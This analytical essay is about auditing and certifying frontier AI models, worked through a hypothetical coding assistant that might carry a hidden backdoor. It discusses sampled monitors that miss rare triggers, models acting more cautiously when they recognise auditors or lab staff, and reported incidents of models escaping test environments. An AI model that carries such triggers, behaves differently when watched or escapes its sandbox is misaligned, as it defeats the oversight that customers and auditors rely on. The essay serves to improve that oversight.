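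For now the question is theoretical, because nobody can audit at the two upper levels. *Frontier AI Auditing* asks governments, philanthropists and the companies to pay for research that would make such audits possible at a reasonable cost. Some of its authors work for organisations that test AI models or other products, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and those organisations would presumably get some of the resulting work.

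### Six companies and the White House

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

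Each company promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned, and ensure that they don't break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

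Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord's third promise, under which the auditor assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the accord also promises that the four layers together will give customers and the public confidence that the technology itself is operating as intended. An auditor's finding that the controls operate as intended implies that the models do too only if those controls would catch the behaviour in question.

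For example, the coding assistant's developer might send one answer in 1,000 to a grader that looks for security holes. If the grader checks 10,000 answers a day and its alarms reach the right people, an auditor can truthfully report that the control operates as intended. But a trigger that occurs in one request in 50 million would appear in the graded sample only about once every 14 years. The auditor would have to ask how rare a behaviour the control can detect to learn this, which the third promise doesn't require.

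An audit of controls could still prevent some incidents. Mascellino links the accord's wording on hacking to a series of disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI about models escaping their test environments. An auditor who checked whether the test environments were closed off might well have found the configuration error behind Anthropic's incidents, without having to predict what a model would do once online.

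The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, says each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls are to follow by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

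The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before they must have standards to be audited against. Auditors need time to plan, so this isn't a serious fault in itself, but an audit in the ISO/IEC sense can't begin until the requirements exist. The companies are also to write the standards themselves.

The auditors' job is also unclear. Under the White House statement, the companies are to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". Stan's headline assigns the monitoring to the auditors, but the table in the same article assigns it only to the internal team. The difference matters because monitoring is itself one of the controls, and a firm can't independently judge whether its own monitoring works.

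Under the accord, the auditors' reports go to the board committee. None of the four promises includes publishing them, so a buyer of the coding assistant might learn that an audit took place but not what the auditor concluded.

### "Substantially complied"

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which became law in July 2026, requires some AI developers to retain an independent auditor every year. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and had revenue of over $500 million, including affiliates, in the previous year. The requirement starts in January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies.

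*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a note from the law firm Skadden, describes the audit as a check on the developer's compliance with the Act and on the developer's internal controls for complying. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains each deviation and recommends improvements. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, adds that the report must cover the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest, and that the lead auditor must sign it.

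Much of the auditor's work is checking whether the developer kept its own promises. The Act requires every large developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects unreleased weights and how it responds to incidents. The developer chooses the thresholds and the methods. If the coding assistant's developer promises in its framework to screen a stated share of the training data for poisoning, an auditor can check whether the staff did so, but almost any effort will satisfy a promise of "appropriate measures against hidden behaviour".

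Developers have a reason to prefer the vaguer promise, because each precise commitment creates another way to break the law. If a developer breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The incentive may be weak, since $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for even the smallest company covered. Customers can also read the published framework and may think less of a vague one.

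The framework concerns only catastrophic risk. The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as posted on the state legislature's website, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people. The law firms' summaries give an alternative criterion of more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Suppose the assistant's trigger produces 73 security holes a year and each costs a customer $1 million. The damage would total $73 million, but each incident would fall far below the $1 billion threshold. The developer could apparently leave this kind of failure out of its framework, and the auditor could still report full compliance.

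The Act also applies to sufficiently dangerous hidden behaviour after it has appeared. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe that one has occurred. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. This exclusion is sensible, since developers would otherwise have to report every successful test, but it means that the duty to report begins only when the behaviour has appeared outside such a test.

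The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the auditor must get all necessary materials and must respect the developer's security and confidentiality rules. A developer might refuse access to the model's weights by arguing that they aren't "necessary", since an auditor can establish whether the developer followed its framework without inspecting them, unless the framework mentions such inspection. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. DLA Piper finds no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to the full report.

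The Act also requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Financial auditors have written detailed rules for such standards over many decades, but auditors of AI models have no comparable rules. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, reprints a *Chicago Tribune* column with the complaint that the law describes "a profession that does not exist". Developers and auditors have until 2028 to create this profession.

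### Other states, Congress and the European Union

Other states have so far required less of developers, though some have begun to regulate auditors. The table draws partly on *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that gave input on the Illinois bill and testified for the California bills.

| Law | What it does about outside audits |
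|---|---|
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Require developers to publish safety frameworks, but no audit |
| California SB 813 | Asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors |
| California AB 1405 | Creates a register and bars unregistered firms from offering or conducting AI audits |
| Virginia HB 797 | Orders a study of how to license auditors |

A federal law could replace part of the Illinois law. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal regime if its requirements are at least substantially equivalent and include independent audits. The White House accord imposes no requirements, so it seems unlikely to qualify. DLA Piper says independent audits are under consideration in the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress. The Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers, according to Levi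 and colleagues.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a "conformity assessment" shows whether a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements. The list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants and controlling some safety components. A general coding assistant isn't on the list, so its developer would not need an assessment. For most listed uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself and signs a declaration, which is distinct from certification in the ISO/IEC vocabulary.

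The EU requirements do cover behaviour. A high-risk system needs an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and, where appropriate, measures to prevent and detect poisoning of its training data. But the Act doesn't set a maximum failure rate or specify how much poisoning those measures must catch. If an outside body takes part, it can ask for access to the trained model and its parameters only after other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for most of the listed uses.

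The coding assistant's underlying model may fall under separate duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, reduce any "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026, and it can also run its own evaluation of a model. These duties concern the model's behaviour more directly than the Illinois audit does, but they don't lead to a certificate. A developer that searched hard for a hidden trigger and missed it could still have complied fully. Cooley (2026), another law firm, groups parts of the AI Act with the Californian and New York laws because developers mostly assess and disclose their own risks under all of them.

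### Who chooses the auditor, and who approves them?

Under both the Illinois law and the accord, the developer hires the auditor. Illinois forbids either of them to have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These rules help, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to please the developer.

The choice of auditor matters even if all auditors are honest, because searches for hidden behaviour have uncertain results. Suppose the assistant has a backdoor, and each of five auditors has an independent 90% chance of catching it. If a third party assigns one of them, the assistant has a 10% chance of passing. If the developer can quietly try all five and keep the most favourable report, the chance is 41%. To prevent this, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard terms of engagement. It also recommends that auditors disclose their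 financial relationships, and it calls for waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers and urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Garcia and Siegel Singh propose that developers no longer choose their own auditors. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. This would stop participating companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, but the companies with the most to hide could stay out. The clearinghouse could also face political influence, and Garcia and Siegel Singh themselves argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. They would have private firms do the audits and the government oversee the firms, which reduces the exposure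 to politics but doesn't remove it.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to make the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise through audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from a rule that favoured accredited firms, but the accord's wording supports the criticism. Desai also warns that a firm may judge controls it helped to design, and that customers may mistake a favourable but narrow report for an endorsement of the whole system.

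Desai cites as a sign of progress a joint product from the accountants' body AICPA and AIUC, the AI Underwriting Company. It pairs a SOC 2 examination with a certification called AIUC-1, which includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. This is closer to an outcome claim than a SOC 2 report alone, because somebody tests what the agent does. But a test of a few thousand tasks, even repeated every quarter, would almost certainly miss a trigger that occurs in one request in 50 million.

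*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke a firm's accreditation, modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American public companies. Transparency Coalition puts more weight on reputation and recalls Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's books. Reputation works less well for rarely triggered behaviour, because it depends on mistakes coming to light. A company with false accounts will often run out of money eventually, but a coding assistant with an unused backdoor can work well for years, and the auditor who missed the backdoor will look as competent as any other.

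An accreditor could get around this by testing auditors blind on model organisms and clean models, and publishing each firm's detection and false-alarm rates. Buyers would learn more from these rates than from a list of the firm's qualifications, at least for the kinds of behaviour the accreditor had planted.

*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group, warns that a poorly designed system of assessment could protect AI companies more than people. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much. If a hidden trigger caused an incident, the coding assistant's developer could point to several years of clean audits, and few people would ask whether any of the auditors had looked for a trigger.

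### Can the methods keep up?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with about as much access as the company's own risk teams and the right to publish what they find. The experts quoted in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* were mostly sceptical. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks that auditors mainly need access to people, and that a million documents are no more useful to them than none. But he also expects auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff to find criticism harder. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, has the same worry. It isn't obvious how auditors could spend enough time with the staff to understand the work without coming to like them.

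Chiodo is right that documents alone would not be enough for a compliance audit, which is meant to establish what people really did. But the staff know no more about an accidental trigger than the documents record, and the auditor would learn more with the weights and permission to train the model.

Under Amodei's proposal, Anthropic could redact information from the published report if it is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but not if it is merely unfavourable. If an auditor discovered the password that makes the coding assistant insert security holes, the password would clearly be security-sensitive, so the company would have good grounds for redacting the most important detail in the report. The auditor could reasonably agree, provided the report still disclosed that a backdoor existed and what it did.

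Models may also respond to who is examining them. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that one model tended to answer more cautiously, and to reason longer and more critically, when the user appeared to work at an AI laboratory. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says newer ones no longer do so visibly. A certifier who sends the 3,000 tasks from an account in the audit firm's name may therefore be testing how the assistant treats auditors. Ordinary customer accounts would cost little more and avoid at least that clue.

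Chiodo wants auditors to go further and sample the model's behaviour when it detects no monitoring. Steinhardt objects that random samples of real conversations don't help anyone anticipate a new problem. Each seems right about a different kind of fault. Real traffic would soon expose an assistant that often misbehaves when it detects no monitoring, but auditors have to search deliberately for a backdoor that its owner has not yet used. They also need to know whether the search measures what they think it does, which the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes as notoriously difficult, despite a great deal of research.

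Qualified auditors are also scarce. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because nobody else can judge that part of the work. By this standard, the coding assistant's certifier would need specialists in training data, model training, security and the software around the model, and much of that expertise is inside the companies under audit. The six companies that signed the accord have promised to hire their auditors within the same few weeks.

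## How should an honest certificate be worded, and when should it lapse?

Auditors eventually have to sign a written statement, whoever hires them. The coding assistant's certifier might consider any of the seven below, listed from most to least supportable.

| Statement | Evidence it needs | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| We carried out these procedures. | The test plan and complete logs, including discarded runs | A missing or invented run |
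| This is the model we examined. | A cryptographic hash of the weights, and copies of the standing instructions, tools and filters | A developer who answered the tests with a different model |
| We tried these named triggers and saw no failure. | The exact inputs, repeated runs, and a grader that has caught known failures | A failure in the logs that the grader missed |
| The failure rate is below x on this distribution. | Random draws, a stated confidence level and a measured grader error | A true rate above x, because of bad luck, a biased sample or missed failures |
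| The training records show no unexplained step. | Records from the first day of training, and partial reruns | An odd step that the reviewer overlooked |
| Restrictions outside the model limit the damage even if a trigger fires. | An exact rule, hard testing of the restriction, and checks on the installed version | A way around the restriction |
| The model has no hidden behaviour. | A method that covers every possible input, which nobody has for a large language model | One trigger |

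The statements about procedures, identity and named triggers describe past events, so the certifier can verify them in the ISO/IEC sense. However, if a named trigger works only one time in ten, a tester who tries it three times has a 73% chance of seeing no failure, and needs 29 tries for a 95% chance of seeing one. The statement about named triggers also covers only the triggers on the list.

The statement about training records is narrow too, since a poisoned document can look like ordinary public code.

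Auditors cannot currently certify that a model has no hidden behaviour. They can't find a trigger that needs a secret signature by querying the model, nobody has measured how often detectors that use the model's weights miss a trigger, and training records reveal little about hidden behaviour that arose by accident.

A certifier could sign a probability instead, such as "we think it 93% likely that the model has no hidden behaviour". This would make the doubt explicit, but the number would depend mostly on the certifier's initial belief, and buyers couldn't check it. Weather forecasters earn trust in their percentages because people can compare them with the next day's weather, whereas a hidden behaviour may never come to light.

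### Certifying the system around the model

The certifier can support the statement about limited damage without knowing whether a trigger exists. Suppose the assistant runs in a sealed environment that can reach only the network addresses its customer has approved. Engineers can test this by taking the model's place and using any commands they like to try to send data elsewhere. They don't have to find the trigger, because they act as though it had already fired.

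This statement describes the system around the model. It can stay true even if the developer replaces the model with a worse one, and it can become false if a customer switches the restriction off. Anthropic's models reached the real internet during security exercises because of a configuration error, so the certifier has to check the environment customers use as well as its design.

The statement is low in the table because many kinds of damage are hard to put into a rule. The rule for network access is short, and the claim there may well be better supported than the failure rate. But no restriction can block security holes in the code outright, because writing code is the assistant's job. The company could require a programmer to approve every change, but that limits the damage only as far as programmers notice the holes.

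### Opinions, and refusals to give one

Financial auditors have standard forms for reporting how much they could establish. In an unmodified opinion, the auditor concludes that the accounts as a whole are right in all material respects. Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, sets out the alternatives in *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), its edition of IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 705 (Revised)*. The auditor first asks whether there is a material error or only a lack of evidence, then judges whether the effects are "pervasive", which roughly means that they spread beyond one part of the accounts or affect a large share of them.

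| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found an error | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor couldn't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

If the coding assistant inserted security holes only when writing in one old programming language, a certifier could give a qualified opinion that the assistant meets the requirements "except for" its work in that language. A buyer who doesn't use the language could ignore the exception. A certifier can't write such an exception for a trigger nobody has found, because "except for the possible effects of hidden triggers" could cover any request. The certifier should therefore disclaim an opinion on whether the assistant behaves safely in general. An auditor who disclaims states that they express no opinion, explains why, and writes that they were engaged to audit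 the accounts instead of claiming to have audited them.

Under IAASA's text, an auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole can't give a clean opinion on one part of them in the same report, because the two would contradict each other. A certifier who copied the whole rule would have to leave out the result of the 3,000 tasks, which is worth having. It seems better to offer no overall opinion in the first place. The certifier can give separate conclusions on narrow questions, as the IAASB's general assurance standard allows, and state that there is no conclusion on hidden behaviour. Readers could still overlook that statement, so it has to be at least as prominent as the good task result.

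Auditors also have a procedure for clients who hold back evidence. If management restricts the work after the auditor has accepted it, and the restriction looks likely to affect the opinion, the auditor asks management to lift it. If management refuses, the auditor normally takes the matter to the board and looks for the evidence elsewhere. If that fails and the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor withdraws or, where that isn't possible, disclaims an opinion. Whenever auditors modify an opinion for lack of evidence, they must say why the evidence is missing. An AI certifier should do the same, since it matters a great deal to a buyer whether nobody knows how to test for the behaviour or the developer refused access.

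### What readers infer

Accountants have worried since at least 1974 about an "expectation gap" between what auditors do and what the public thinks they do. *Closing the expectation gap in audit* (2019), by the accountants' body ACCA, reports a survey of 11,000 people in 11 countries. Only 34% picked the correct description of an auditor's role, and 55% agreed that companies wouldn't fail if auditors did their job as they should.

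Much of the public wants more assurance than any auditor can give. *The audit expectation gap* (Quick, 2020) reviews decades of research, including a 1994 survey in which 47% of American investors wanted absolute assurance that accounts contained no material errors, and 71% wanted the same assurance about fraud. Fraud is the closer parallel to a planted backdoor, because someone is trying to hide it from the auditor. Another study in the review found that many investors believed auditors had checked information outside the financial statements when they hadn't. A buyer of the coding assistant could similarly assume that a certificate for the web version covers the phone app.

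Careful wording helps, but apparently not enough. In *Managing Expectations*, Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025) gave roughly 110 experienced auditors and 120 business students, who stood in for private investors, a company's disclosure about its water use. Each also read an auditor's report that gave either limited or reasonable assurance. The students trusted the disclosure less when the assurance was limited, so they had understood the difference, but they still trusted it significantly more than the auditors did. With reasonable assurance, the two groups' confidence didn't differ significantly.

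Bhaskar and colleagues required participants to answer questions about the report's wording correctly before continuing. A buyer who skims a certificate would probably understand its wording less well. In a different experiment, reported in *The Influence of Sustainability Assurance Report Level and Format on Investor Judgments*, participants thought that a limited assurance report conveyed more assurance than a reasonable one. Perhaps "reasonable" sounds grudging to people who don't know that it is the higher grade. An AI certifier would do well to avoid both terms on the front page.

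Adding explanation to a certificate can backfire. Quick describes a British experiment from 1991 in which a longer audit report changed readers' views but also raised their expectations about matters it didn't mention. In an Australian study, new wording removed some misunderstandings and created others. Since it is hard to predict how readers will interpret a sentence, certifiers should test drafts on them. They could give a draft to 100 buyers and ask whether the assistant might still contain a backdoor. If 40 answer no, the draft needs rewriting, even if it is accurate.

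### A certificate for the coding assistant

A short certificate might read as follows. The details beyond the 3,000 tasks and the ten million requests are invented.

> We examined version 4.2 of the coding assistant as customers of the web editor received it on 11 January 2027, including the model weights (hash in Annex A), standing instructions, file, command and search tools, and content filter. We did not examine the phone app. We drew 3,000 tasks at random from customers' requests in November and December 2026, ran each once, and found no inserted security hole, no deletion outside the customer's project and no unapproved data transfer. With 95% confidence, our grader would detect such a failure in fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests like these. **At ten million requests a day, that still allows for nearly 10,000 failures a day.** The grader caught 190 of 200 faults we planted, so the true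 number could be somewhat higher. We also tried the 40 published triggers in Annex B, 30 times each, and saw no failure. Two of our engineers took the assistant's place for ten days and could not send data to an address the customer had not approved. **The assistant may have a hidden behaviour that a rare or secret condition sets off. We know of no test that could rule this out.** The developer refused us access to its training records, so we have no conclusion on how it made the model. This certificate ends on 11 July 2027, or earlier if the developer changes the weights, instructions, tools or filter, if it offers the assistant for a new use, or if anyone publishes a trigger that works on it. The certificate's current status and a form for reporting failures are at the address below.

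The certifier gives the bound as a daily count, because "fewer than 1 in 1,000" sounds reassuring to anyone who doesn't know the volume, and leaves out the word "safe". A developer might object that no competitors include the sentence about hidden behaviour in their advertising, although it is just as true of their products.

### What should end a certificate

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) offers a detailed model. It sets the rules for EUCC, the EU security certification scheme that succeeds its members' Common Criteria schemes. A certificate holder promises that every product it sells under the certificate is "strictly identical" to the certified one. The holder may advertise the certification only within the stated scope, and must stop at once when the certificate expires or the certifier suspends or withdraws it. A certificate normally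 lasts five years at most.

When the certificate holder changes the product, it sends the certifier an analysis of the effects, and the certifier decides whether the change is minor or major. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* defines a major change as one that may adversely affect the assurance in the certificate. A major change requires a new evaluation, which can reuse earlier results that still apply. Several minor changes can add up to a major one, and even a bug fix can count as major because its effects are hard to predict.

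New weights for the coding assistant would clearly be a major change. A change to its standing instructions should probably count as one too, even if it is only a sentence long. In conventional software, an engineer can often show which parts of a program a change can't affect. Nobody can do that for a sentence that the model reads before every request, and one added line sharply reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating in peralice's experiment. A new tool gives the model new ways to do harm, and the 3,000 tasks provide no evidence about them.

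If the developer edits the instructions every week, a strict rule would end a six-month certificate within days. The EU scheme partly solves this by certifying the update procedure in advance. The assistant's certifier could agree on an automatic test of 3,000 fresh tasks for each new set of instructions, and list the version on the certificate if it passes. The developer would have to publish the failed runs too. Otherwise it could try 26 slightly different versions, each of which fails once in 1,000 requests, and have about a 74% chance that at least one passes.

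If the assistant is put to a new use, the bound may no longer hold, even if the product doesn't change. Suppose 2% of the sampled requests involved medical software. The clean record is compatible with a 5% failure rate on those requests if the assistant never fails on the others. If hospitals then adopt the assistant and medical software grows to 20% of its work, the overall failure rate could be 1%, ten times the certified bound. The developer can monitor traffic for such shifts, so the certificate could state how large a shift would end it.

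A newly published trigger changes the threat to a product even if the product itself hasn't changed. In the EU scheme, such a change can lead to a reassessment, usually by the laboratory that did the original evaluation. If the product passes, the certifier confirms the certificate or issues one with a later expiry date. If it fails, the certifier withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope. Companies often build products on somebody else's certified component, so if the component's certificate holder learns of a possible flaw that affects those products, it must tell the holders of the certificates that depend on its own. A developer whose model underlies 80 coding assistants should have the same duty.

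The European Commission's timetable suits chips better than online services. A certifier can suspend a certificate for up to 42 days while the holder finds a remedy, and the national authority can extend this to a year. The holder has to tell buyers about the suspension and the reasons for it, leaving out details that would help an attacker. In 42 days, customers would send the coding assistant 420 million requests, and once the trigger was published, anybody could use it, not only the backdoor's owner. However, the developer can block a published password for all customers within an hour, which no chip maker can do for cards in people's wallets. The EU scheme would let a holder with an approved patching procedure release a similar critical fix while the laboratory is still evaluating it. But blocking one string doesn't remove the behaviour, and retraining the model to remove it would produce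 new weights.

Frequent recertification is already normal for some products. *Infineon Security Controller IFX_CCI_00000Fh*, a record in the sec-certs certificate database, shows six certificates for one family of smartcard chips between September 2018 and December 2025. Nearly all had a term of five years, but a new certificate replaced each of the first five after 14 to 21 months. In the 2023 review, evaluators ran improved penetration tests, which led to new restrictions in the user instructions. The 2024 certificate kept the 2023 expiry date, so recertification doesn't always extend the term. Repeated evaluations can also miss the same flaw each time, as the 80 evaluations before EUCLEAK did.

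A fixed expiry date is still a useful backstop for changes that nobody noticed or reported, but it does not replace checks in between. National authorities in the EU scheme must sample at least 4% of certificates each year, chosen by risk, so most certificates could run their full term without being sampled. Retesting an online assistant is much cheaper than retesting a chip, and the certifier could do it every month from ordinary customer accounts.

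### Would anyone read it?

One objection is that buyers will ignore a certificate with so many reservations. ACCA quotes the British competition authority's view that most people will never read an auditor's opinion on a company's accounts. A purchasing manager choosing between two AI assistants may prefer the one with a plain "certified safe" badge to the one whose certifier admits it could fail 10,000 times a day.

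This is a serious practical problem, but it doesn't justify stronger wording. A buyer who ignores a hedged certificate is about as well informed as before, while one who believes an inflated certificate may give the assistant access to systems it should never touch. Security teams and insurers are also paid to read the certificate, and they can turn its details into contract terms. A bank's lawyers could require that the network restriction stay on and that the developer report any new weights within a day.

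The badge on the other product is harder to deal with, because a single honest certifier can't prevent it. The EU scheme prevents it with rules for everyone who uses its mark. It bans self-assessment, and the label carries a code that links to the certificate's scope, current status and history. Developers of AI assistants would need a comparable common scheme or an enforced law against misleading badges.

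### Weak seals and untrustworthy sellers

A more damaging objection is that a certificate that is easy to get attracts the sellers who least deserve it. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, tested this on privacy seals for websites. The best-known certifier, TRUSTe, charged sites an annual fee and relied heavily on their descriptions of their own practices. Edelman compared TRUSTe's members with about half a million popular sites, using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested sites by signing up for mailing lists and installing downloads.

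SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of TRUSTe-certified sites as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of other sites. The difference remained after Edelman allowed for popularity and type of site, and when he compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms. Certified sites also seem to have become less trustworthy over time. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by this measure, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 were. This trend is less certain than the difference between certified and other sites, because Edelman had to judge the early members by their later behaviour.

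TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the finding, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman, because a certifier that rejects one applicant in eight can still certify a bad group if enough of the applicants are bad. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. SiteAdvisor's tests also covered junk mail and unwanted software, which TRUSTe's rules largely didn't address. The study therefore suggests that a seal can accurately show that a site follows the certifier's rules while buyers draw the wrong conclusion about the seller, but it doesn't show that TRUSTe's members broke those rules.

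Edelman shows that a seal is useful only if trustworthy sellers receive it more often than untrustworthy ones. In the data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. In the coding assistant example, a developer who has planted a password is about as likely to pass the 3,000 tasks as an equally competent one who hasn't. If developers with something to hide are also keener to get a certificate, buyers should trust certified assistants slightly less than others.

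A certificate should include some requirements that are harder for dishonest developers to meet than for honest ones. An honest developer that opens its training records to an outsider spends money and gives up some secrecy, but a dishonest one also risks exposure. The record of BBBOnLine, a rival to TRUSTe that examined applicants in more detail, mildly supports this approach. Only three of its 287 certified sites in the sample (about 1%) were untrustworthy, though with so few sites that could easily be luck. Its strictness also kept it small. It had issued only 631 certificates, and it later closed the programme to new applicants. A law like Illinois's partly avoids this trade-off between strictness and coverage, because it requires an audit of every large developer, not just those that volunteer.

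A certifier also has to be willing to revoke certificates. By one count that Edelman cites, TRUSTe revoked two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything. TRUSTe's terms also prohibited users from relying on its certifications, which few people who saw the seal can have known.

### Incident reports, liability and insurance

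Edelman suggests that regulators either require certifiers to publish the complaints they receive or collect complaints themselves. A public register of complaints about the coding assistant would let outsiders check the certifier's claims against customers' experience. One confirmed security hole wouldn't contradict a bound that allows for thousands a day, but a hole that appears every time a request contains a certain phrase would prove that the assistant has a trigger. If a trigger fires 73 times a year and customers notice and report one hole in 100, the register would have about an even chance of receiving at least one report within a year. Somebody would still have to recognise that the hole was more than an ordinary bug, so reports should include the full request and the exact version of the assistant.

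Edelman also proposes making certifiers liable when they fall short of a reasonable standard of care. Full liability for every hidden behaviour would probably end certification. If one certified assistant in 100 had a backdoor that cost customers $73 million, the expected bill would be $730,000 per certificate, which may well exceed the fee. It is more workable to make certifiers pay only for carelessness, such as failing to test the published triggers or keeping a certificate in force after learning that the weights had changed. This gives certifiers a reason to take care, but a customer harmed by a trigger that no competent auditor could have found would get nothing from them.

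Insurance can cover that remaining loss, because an insurer can agree to pay regardless of fault. Claims would also reveal incidents that customers might otherwise not report. But an insurer has no better way of finding a rare trigger than the certifier does, and no record of past losses to base a price on. It would probably also limit the payout, since one published trigger could harm every customer on the same day. Restrictions outside the model reduce the largest possible loss whatever triggers exist, so an insurer has good reason to charge less for an assistant that has them.
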